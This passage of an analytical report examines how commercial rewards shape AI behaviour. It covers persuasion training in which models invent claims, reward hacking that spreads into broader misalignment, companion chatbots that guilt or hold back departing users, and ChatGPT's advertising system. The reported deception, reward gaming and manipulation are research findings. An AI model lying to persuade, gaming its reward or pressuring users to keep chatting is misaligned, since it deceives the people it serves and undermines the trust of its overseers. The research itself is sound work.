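To test whether the gains depended on simulated customers, the researchers showed real people pairs of pitches for 49 products. Each pair had one pitch from the original Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% the simulation had predicted.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated customers to persuade real ones, and simulated customers are much cheaper. The evidence is probably weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies, because that calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, although only 38 people made them and 19 people judged each pair. The test also measured only the gain, not whether the participants had come to believe anything false about the products.

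Harm rose less consistently with a second simulated audience. El and Zou replaced the 20 characters with demographic profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, by as much as 8.8 points. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%. But unsupported figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. The harm from training therefore seems to depend on what the audience likes.

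El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. A rule against political content protects voters, and perhaps OpenAI's reputation, but it doesn't cover the tasks that most businesses would pay for.

### Rewarding persuasion alone

Researchers can count a model's falsehoods more easily when they know every fact it is entitled to use. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) set up such a test in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of trials between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger one played a juror and stated the probability that it would convict after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the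 rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

After 100 rounds of training, the prosecutors were much more persuasive. With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the smaller prosecutor raised the probability by 49 points before training and by 86 points after. It also invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. Prosecutors used more pressure too, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

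The trained model used false information in 73% of trials when the juror began undecided, and in nearly all trials when the juror was stubborn. If this carries over to commerce, a sales model trained on sceptical customers would learn to lie more than one trained on customers who were ready to buy.

The researchers examined 8,800 trials to see which methods were associated with larger changes in the juror's opinion, after allowing for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the most effective, but so were logical argument and anchoring, which the researchers class as legitimate. The reward did not depend on whether the persuasion was honest, so training favoured whichever methods were easiest to learn.

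Some of the invented claims were probably errors rather than lies, encouraged by the reward because they happened to persuade. When the researchers asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, the models often answered yes. They got worse at spotting inventions as training went on, even though the inventions were becoming more obvious. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. Either kind of falsehood can lead a customer to buy the wrong product, but a company would need a different remedy for a model that can't recognize its false claims than for one that can and makes them anyway.

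Wei and colleagues had some success with remedies, and got the best results by combining a guide to acceptable methods, a few honest examples to learn from, and a reward penalty for dishonest methods. With all three, the small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Training a model to detect invented claims did not reliably make it more honest. A company can therefore reduce the harm, but it has to measure dishonesty and accept some loss of persuasive power.

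### Whether the effects spread beyond the trained task

If training a model on sales made its sales pitches slightly less accurate, the damage would be limited to its customers. It would be much more serious if the training changed the model's values so that it also became deceptive with its developers or in tasks unrelated to selling.

Narrow training can have broad effects of this kind, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama on either correct or badly mistaken medical advice. They then tested, on material that wasn't about medicine, how often each copy reasoned correctly in writing but gave a deceptive final answer. The copy trained on mistaken advice was deceptive 34.5% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the copy trained on correct advice.

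Reward hacking is a closer parallel than training on bad advice supplied by researchers, because it involves a reward. A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in the company's real training environments for coding also misbehaved in unrelated situations.

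Researchers outside Anthropic have since found the same effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute followed up the work using models and code that anyone can inspect. They found the effect, but misalignment rates were low. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication in a simple open-source environment, with results averaged over four or five training runs per condition. Reward hacking again increased misalignment on other tests.

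*Shallow Beliefs* also reports that making the training tasks harder to cheat on reduced the effect, as did inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. A plausible explanation for the second result is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to disobey more generally, while one that cheats with permission learns only the shortcut. Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, but they concede that low misalignment rates and wide error bars make their results hard to interpret.

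There is some evidence that behaviour learned from rewards resembling commercial ones spreads to similar tasks. A model that Williams and colleagues trained to give bad advice about risky choices also lied about bookings, a task it was never trained on. Wei and colleagues tested their prosecutor models as house sellers and nutritionists, and the larger model more than doubled its invented claims in these roles too. But all these tasks involve getting a favourable response from someone, so a model could carry over a habit of saying whatever works without changing more deeply.

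Another experiment by Hu and colleagues is the most direct test of a wider change. They had Llama act as a therapist for simulated users, some of whom were "biased" and wanted approval for harmful choices such as drinking again. They then trained Llama on the conversations these users rated highest. On the same general test as before, the trained model was deceptive 27.9% of the time when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, 28.8% when 20% were, and 36.5% when all were.

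Hu and colleagues conclude that 10% of biased users is enough to make a model noticeably more deceptive. Their percentages imply a test of about 180 answers, so the increase at 10% is roughly four deceptive answers, and the rate fell again at 20%. The rise when all users were biased is stronger evidence, though a second training method produced a smaller rise, to 32.2%. With only biased users, the model may have become more deceptive because it was learning from bad advice, as in the medical experiment. That would still matter to a company, because the bad advice would enter its training data through users' approval.

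The evidence that commercial rewards cause broad misalignment is weaker than the evidence that reward hacking in coding does. El and Zou looked for harm only in the tasks they trained models on. Han and colleagues trained a model on the reactions of real Meta users, but they measured its helpfulness and safety in conversation, not whether it would deceive or sabotage in unrelated work.

The success of inoculation prompting is one reason to expect wider effects from some commercial training. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the facts, then rewarded messages whether or not they were faithful, so a model that won by inventing a detail was rewarded for disobeying. If disobedience is what spreads to other behavior, this kind of training is riskier than openly asking a model for exaggerated advertising copy. A company would be especially likely to create that conflict, because its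 written instructions have to forbid deception while training on sales may reward it.

Researchers could test this with fairly little computing by giving the models from *Moloch's Bargain* the same broad tests that other teams used after reward hacking. All of the paper's reported experiments together took about 75 hours on a single high-end chip.

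## Companion chatbots

Companion apps sell friendship or romance with a chatbot, so the company makes money from the attachment the customer wants. Someone who talks to a companion every night may be getting what they paid for, so long conversations are weaker evidence of distortion here than they would be for ChatGPT. How these apps respond when a user wants to stop is more revealing.

### How attachment earns money

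Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, according to De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. These apps lose many of their users in the long run, so even an app that relies on subscriptions has a financial reason to strengthen users' bond with its chatbot.

Replika gives each user a single companion and advertises it as "the AI companion who cares". In early 2023 the company removed the companion's ability to exchange erotic messages, and users reported something like grief. The episode shows how much power the company has over its users, though it isn't evidence that Replika was exploiting them, since it was taking away something they wanted. The company can change a person's partner with a software update, and someone who would grieve over the change is unlikely to cancel over a small price rise.

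On Character.AI, users create characters for other users to chat with. The platform has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Despite this heavy use, the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, saying that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*), or roughly 70 cents per monthly user. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

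The conversations are also worth money. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* quotes a court filing by 40 state attorneys general, saying that Character.AI uses chats, including what people reveal about their emotions and health, for "monetization" and to train its product. The winning bidder in the bankruptcy auction, a new company called Smirks and Pangs, would receive the chat histories of adult users. Character.AI says this lets people keep their characters, and that no data from users under 18 will be transferred. The states objected that the contract would not require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Adams described the new owner as committed to the platform's safety standards. The court in Delaware set a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December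 2026.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and in 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share rose above half in the longest conversations. An app can detect from a goodbye that the user is about to leave, and the researchers wanted to know how companion apps respond.

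Researchers opened fresh conversations on six popular companion apps and had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges. They then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each of the 1,200 replies, 200 per app, was emotionally manipulative. The share judged manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and zero on Flourish.

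The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average of the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The abstract also refers to "real farewells", although the user was simulated.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye and continued the conversation. In about 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot's character physically held the user back within the story.

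The lack of manipulation by Flourish fits the idea that commercial incentives cause it, because Flourish is a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. But Flourish is also a wellness product, while many of the others offer fictional characters, and a character written as jealous may try to stop users from leaving because the role calls for it. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the clinginess may come from the people who wrote the characters.

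Chai also doesn't fit a simple commercial explanation well. It had openly trained its chatbots to keep people writing, as Irvine and colleagues described, yet it had the lowest rate of the behaviour of the five. De Freitas and colleagues say it is unclear whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else, and whether the designers know how common it is.

### Whether the pressure works

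The researchers measured the effect by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye, and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a curt neutral one, in a short exchange on an imagined app. They rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using it.

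| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's claim that manipulation raises engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, from a baseline near zero. The largest increase in time spent was 82 seconds.

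People stayed out of curiosity, anger or politeness rather than enjoyment. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment unchanged, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, as users pushed back ("Are you threatening me?"). Many users were polite. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. One person suggested talking again after eight that evening, even though the chatbot had just written that it grabbed them by the arm.

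The experiment probably overstates the effect on people who really want to leave. Participants were doing a paid task and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to continue. The neutral farewell also ended the conversation, while the most effective reply left a sentence unfinished, and people would want to hear the rest.

The risk to the company depended heavily on the tactic. Holding users back or claiming to exist only for them made people much more inclined to quit and to warn others. The promise of one more thing kept people longest and had no detectable effect on their inclination to do either. A company that ran an A/B test would therefore probably drop the cruder tactics and keep the subtle one, even if nobody had decided to manipulate customers. The promise might still hurt the company later, if users learned that the one more thing was never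 worth hearing, but the study couldn't test this with a single message on an imagined app.

An extra minute and a half does little harm by itself. The study documents a change in users' behavior, but it does not establish whether repeated pressure makes them lose sleep, money or other relationships.

### xAI's companions and "user active seconds"

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in early 2026, quotes source code from the website of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. The code told Ani, an anime-style companion, that she was "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and "possessive of the user", and that she expected "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Instructions for another companion asked for a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now". These were system prompts, so xAI can't offer the innocent explanation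 that the behaviour came from training or from characters written by users, as the other apps can.

The investigation draws on more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, people familiar with Musk's thinking, and internal documents. Two people said that after Musk left his government role in May 2025, he championed a new metric in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. Over the same period, xAI loosened its limits on sexual content. It had told staff who label training data to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By that summer, one team was regularly training Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

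The timing makes it hard to blame the active-seconds metric alone. xAI asked the staff who train Grok to sign a waiver about sexual and disturbing content weeks before Musk left the government, and the reporters describe him promoting the metric only after he left. A general wish for more users could explain both the waiver and the promotion of the metric. The sources connect the two, but none of the published documents records a decision to relax a limit in order to raise active seconds.

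Other features of the companions reward return visits. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok used relationship levels and "streaks" to unlock special clothing for its companions, and sent push notifications to get users to continue sexual scenarios. During long conversations, even companions built for teenagers began replying with the voices and explicit content of the adult ones. A rival, Nomi AI, blocks some extreme material, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, so competition did not force xAI's choice. The newspaper also spoke to Carlos, a user who regretted his sexual conversations with Ani, and to another user who talked to Ani daily and gave feedback to xAI employees in a group chat.

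Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. Their public response to a related scandal over images did not address Ani's jealousy or the usage metric. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said that he was not aware of any naked underage images, that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that the company fixes the problem immediately when someone tricks Grok with a hostile prompt. xAI and X later blocked sexualised edits of real people where such images are illegal, and xAI advertised new safety jobs.

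Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the first 19 days of December. Siddiqui and colleagues take this as a sign that the strategy worked, but the scandal also brought Grok publicity, and downloads don't show how long people kept using it.

### Loneliness and dependence

De Freitas also led some of the main research in favour of companions, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In its longest experiment, people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week and felt less lonely afterwards. The benefit came largely from feeling heard. In a shorter test, a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a stranger.

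*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. A randomly assigned peer is a fairly low standard for comparison, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. It is also unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A peer can also introduce someone to other people.

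Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on topics of their choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot.

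The random assignment supports only modest conclusions. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, but tended to be less emotionally dependent. Voice versions at first looked better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. That last comparison is partly correlational because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

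The most alarming result is a correlation. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the trial. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

OpenAI also surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and analysed conversations automatically. Emotional conversations were common only among a small group of heavy users, who were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. This too is a correlation, from a company studying its own product. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and people who choose an app for romance may behave differently.

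These findings can all be true, because a companion chatbot could make someone feel better every evening and still leave them with fewer friends after a year. A week-long experiment would record only the improvement in mood. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of flattering chatbots, participants reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social lives, a hint of the longer-term effect.

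### The Character.AI lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, alleging that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and refused to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. The companies agreed to settle her case in January 2026, along with similar cases in Texas, Colorado and New York. They promised new safety features for users under 18 but did not disclose any payment.

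As with the suits over ChatGPT, no court has decided whether a chatbot caused a death. The ruling still changed the incentives, because it showed that a companion company could face a trial over its product's design. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025 (Tulfo and Liu, 2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*). In doing so, it gave up some of the use its business depended on.

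States have sued as well. Pennsylvania's case concerns a user-made character called Emilie, who allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. Character.AI replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer (Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*). That defence is reasonable for an obviously fictional character, but much less convincing for one that insists it is qualified when a user asks directly.

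In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement, which could produce evidence about their incentives that outsiders lack. The inquiry gathers information but sets no rules for the companies, and because it focuses on young people, it largely leaves out lonely adults.

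### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was the state's first law on companion chatbots. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled. It must also remind users under 18 every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to keep certain explicit content from them. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* notes that the law excludes customer service bots, video game features and common voice assistants.

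Telling users that they are talking to an AI would do little to counter manipulative farewells. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments already knew this and still stayed in the conversation. A reminder after three hours also comes too late for most users, even on an app where people average two hours a day.

In September 2026, California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with much stronger ones. SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new companion. By default, a child may use a companion for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, without push notifications or lasting memory, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Character.AI's average user already spends two hours a day on the service. Operators must also take reasonable measures to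 stop a chatbot from encouraging emotional dependence or flattering a child excessively, according to National Law Review's *NO MORE ENDLESS SCROLLING?*. *NO MORE ENDLESS SCROLLING?* says the duties begin on 1 January 2027, while Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* gives 1 July.

Adam's Law is the most direct attempt so far to regulate users' attachment to chatbots, as well as explicit content and talk of suicide. It protects adults only if an operator applies the children's rules to everyone instead of checking ages. A company that checks ages can still use a jealous companion to keep a lonely 40-year-old talking. Some people will think the law is right to allow this, since adults may choose their own companions, but the choice is less free when the companion pressures them not to leave.

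New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and covers users of every age. Operators must have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues. The law does not address flattery, appeals to guilt or time limits. A further chatbot safety law is due to take effect in New York on 1 January 2027, according to UA.News' *42 US states challenge sale of Character AI chats*.

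The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation of adults. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances.

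De Freitas and colleagues think manipulative farewells fit the Act's description of manipulative techniques. But the Act also requires significant harm, which is a much bigger obstacle because 82 extra seconds would almost certainly not qualify. A regulator would have a better case against an app whose users had lost savings or become seriously ill after months of such pressure, but would still have to show that the pressure was likely to cause the damage. The Act covers systems whose aim or effect is to distort behaviour, but a company could still use the word "purposefully" to argue that nobody designed the technique and that training merely rewarded it. xAI would struggle to argue this about Ani, because her written instructions included jealousy.

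## Advertising in ChatGPT

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and by late October its advertising programme covered 89 countries. OpenAI has promised to keep advertisers' money from influencing ChatGPT's answers, but people outside the company can check only part of that promise.

### From a US test to 89 countries

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presented the advertising plan as a way to give more people access to the company's models. The same day, OpenAI brought ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month subscription, to the United States. The advertising test began on 9 February for logged-in American adults who used ChatGPT free or paid for Go, while Plus, Pro and business accounts stayed free of advertisements. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users could opt out of advertisements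 if they accepted fewer messages a day.

OpenAI first approached large advertisers, asking agencies for clients willing to spend at least $250,000 on the test, according to Digiday's *‘Being very careful’*. It charged per thousand views. Advertisers wanted to pay per click instead, and David Dugan, who runs the advertising business, says in Digiday's *‘There’s two ways to build these platforms’* that OpenAI introduced click pricing ten weeks after launch. OpenAI announced it on 5 May, together with a trial version of a self-service tool for buying advertisements, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI then added software that tracks what people do on an advertiser's site after clicking, so that advertisers can aim for purchases.

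The programme spread to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, and to 31 European markets the same month. On 31 August, OpenAI reported advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and opened self-service buying in Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa. By then, advertisers in most campaigns paid by the click or aimed for an outcome such as a purchase. The programme was in 89 countries on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). In early November, news emerged that OpenAI had signed up two advertising technology firms, Magnite and PubMatic, to auction the ad space it couldn't fill itself.

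Charging by click rather than by view gives OpenAI a larger financial stake in how its answers influence readers. Suppose ChatGPT shows 1,000 advertisements for accounting software at $2 a click. If 1% of readers click, OpenAI earns $20. If the answer above the advertisement makes paid software sound a little more necessary and 1.5% click, OpenAI earns $30. If advertisers paid by view, OpenAI would earn the same amount from those 1,000 advertisements however the answer was worded.

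### How OpenAI chooses an advertisement

Two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the selection system in a post on 21 October. A language model called the orchestrator, separate from the one writing the answer, processes the conversation and infers what the user might want to buy. Someone might ask about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products. As Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* explains, the orchestrator could combine these into a search for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two. If the user has personalisation switched on, the orchestrator also uses past conversations, excluding information that OpenAI considers sensitive.

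The system then retrieves advertisements that are close in meaning to the search. Advertisers can't buy keywords. According to the marketing guide *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), they instead write a hint of up to 280 characters about the situations their product suits, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee to follow it.

The safety checks come next. ChatGPT receives millions of requests a minute, so OpenAI has trained models to apply its written policies automatically. Datta's example in AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* is that the models have to distinguish a person discussing their own mental illness, who should see no advertisement, from a person learning about mental illness in general, who might see one.

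The remaining candidates get scores for relevance and enter an auction. Asad Awan, who leads the engineering of the advertising system, called the pricing "very similar" to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what the runner-up bid and so has little reason to hide what a click is worth. The highest bid can lose to a more relevant one. In a common version of such an auction, each advertisement's score is

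$$s = b \times q$$

where $b$ is the bid and $q$ is a measure of relevance. With invented numbers, a boot maker that bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5 scores 2.0, and a rival that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8 scores 2.4. The rival wins and pays $2.50, the lowest bid that would have matched the boot maker's score. OpenAI also considers such things as a brand's popularity and the quality of the page behind the link.

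The winning advertisement appears on a labelled card below the answer. If no advertisement is suitable, the system shows none, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome". Awan said that someone who had talked about hiking shoes might see an advertisement for a discount on them days later, while asking ChatGPT to revise a work email.

Awan says that the system considers value to the user before value to the advertiser. He gives the sensible example of a traveller who has said they will drive their own car and so shouldn't see an advertisement for a rental. But the system also relies on predicted clicks and purchases, which are imperfect proxies for value to the user. A click on an advertisement for shoes shows that the shoes attracted someone, but not whether that person already owned a good pair.

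### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's central promises have stayed the same since January. It says it labels advertisements clearly, keeps them separate from the answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT writes. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, and never see conversations. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. According to CMOtech, it also promised always to offer a version without advertisements, to put trust ahead of revenue and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. OpenAI can keep the promise about time and still pursue its targets for daily users, since people can return more often without staying longer.

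OpenAI has loosened some of the limits around these promises. In February it said that during the test no advertisement could appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the company had begun to accept some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March. By October, as Datta's example shows, an advertisement could appear near a general conversation about mental illness. OpenAI hadn't broken its word, because it had said in February that it would expand as its safeguards improved, but users who thought the February rule was permanent were mistaken.

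OpenAI also promised guardrails against narrow targeting. According to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*, advertisers complained that they had too few ways to choose their audience, and OpenAI now lets them upload email addresses or phone numbers to reach particular people. This is extremely narrow targeting, though it doesn't give advertisers access to anyone's conversations.

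The same article describes Sponsored Agents, a format that lets users who click on an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by a brand. The brand chooses the material the agent uses to answer. OpenAI's promise of independence covers ChatGPT's own answers, whereas a sponsored agent exists to promote something. Some users who came for impartial advice may not understand the difference, since they are still typing into the same app.

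### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a free account can see whether an advertisement is labelled and where it appears. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* analyses the traffic that ChatGPT sent to a panel of consenting phone users. The advertisements arrived in the data separately from the text of the answer. One account received six advertisements in six conversations, all matched to the topic, though sometimes loosely. For example, a user planning to visit the Great Wall was shown a Grubhub advertisement for Chinese food delivery. The traffic didn't show whether earlier conversations had affected the choice.

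The captured traffic supports OpenAI's account of how it delivers advertisements, but it is weak evidence that the advertisements don't influence the answers. If a model had learned in training to describe advertisers' products favorably, its answers would be biased and the traffic would look the same. This could happen without OpenAI intending it if the company compared candidate models in A/B tests and counted advertising revenue among the results. The traffic can't show whether OpenAI does this.

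A researcher could compare the answers that free users and Plus subscribers get, since only free users see advertisements. The comparison might catch a bias added just for free users. It would miss a bias from training if both groups used the same model, and if they used different models, the answers would differ for other reasons.

Ordinary variation makes any such comparison harder. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search, three times each. The recommended products often changed from one attempt to the next. The API, the version for software developers, is much easier to test, but the researchers could not have relied on it, because ChatGPT's website and its API shared on average only 12% of their displayed source websites for the same question.

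The researchers used ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI shows advertisements only to logged-in users, so the study didn't test whether advertising affects the answers. But the results do suggest how much influence a biased answer could have. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a preference in the first person ("my pick") 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's summaries.

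OpenAI has offered little evidence that ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertising. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" without saying what the metrics were or giving any numbers. Trust is also a poor test of independence, because people can trust a biased adviser. In the experiments on flattery, participants called sycophantic chatbots objective. In June, Digiday found Dugan vague about independent verification. By October OpenAI had arranged pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, which monitor where advertisements appear, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. These firms could help check the rule on sensitive conversations, but their main job is to protect brands from embarrassing placements, and the pilots don't check whether the answers are impartial.

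### How often advertisements appear

The best available figure comes from a 2026 study by Lurie and colleagues, cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. Advertisements were most likely to appear when people asked for product recommendations, and did so in 10 to 14% of those sessions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also cite a large study of ChatGPT use in 2025, in which such requests made up about 2% of conversations. Together, the two figures would mean that direct requests for recommendations produce an advertisement in roughly one of every 400 conversations.

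The overall rate must be higher, because advertisements also appear when users haven't asked about buying anything. Gopalratnam gives the example of a person who wants help formatting a résumé and sees an advertisement for a graphic design platform. Southern reports that SE Ranking, which sells software to marketers, has also measured how often advertisements appear, but it used commercial prompts, which would overstate how often a typical user sees them.

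### Whether the separation will last

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that far more people want to use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it. Benji Shomair, its vice president of monetisation, says in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* that the company's mission to benefit everyone "actually requires" an advertising business. A student who can't afford a subscription is probably better off with a good assistant and a few labelled advertisements than with a worse assistant or none. But the argument justifies only enough advertising to pay for free access, and OpenAI may want to sell far more than that.

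Critics mostly accept that the separation exists now but doubt that it will last. Zoë Hitzig made this argument when she resigned from OpenAI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether users could trust a model trained to generate advertising revenue, and whether ChatGPT can reliably recognise a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for the* cites precedents such as Facebook. The company settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2011, and data on up to 87 million people later reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

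OpenAI's revenue targets make the critics' prediction somewhat more plausible. The company hopes to earn $100 billion a year from advertising by 2030, according to AdExchanger. At the end of August it was earning at an annual rate of $1 billion, less than a dollar for each of its more than one billion weekly users. Even with 2.4 billion weekly users, twice the number it reported in October, it would need more than $40 from each. Some of that growth will come from new countries and more advertisers, without harming the answers. OpenAI would be most tempted to weaken the separation between ads and answers once those sources ran out, so nine months of good behaviour during rapid expansion don't tell us much about how it would act then.

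Yet OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep its promise, because advertising sells poorly if users distrust the assistant. Samantha Jacobson, its vice president of monetisation partnerships, told an industry audience that the company would protect users' trust even at the expense of revenue. But the risk of losing that trust is less of a deterrent if nobody can detect the bias.

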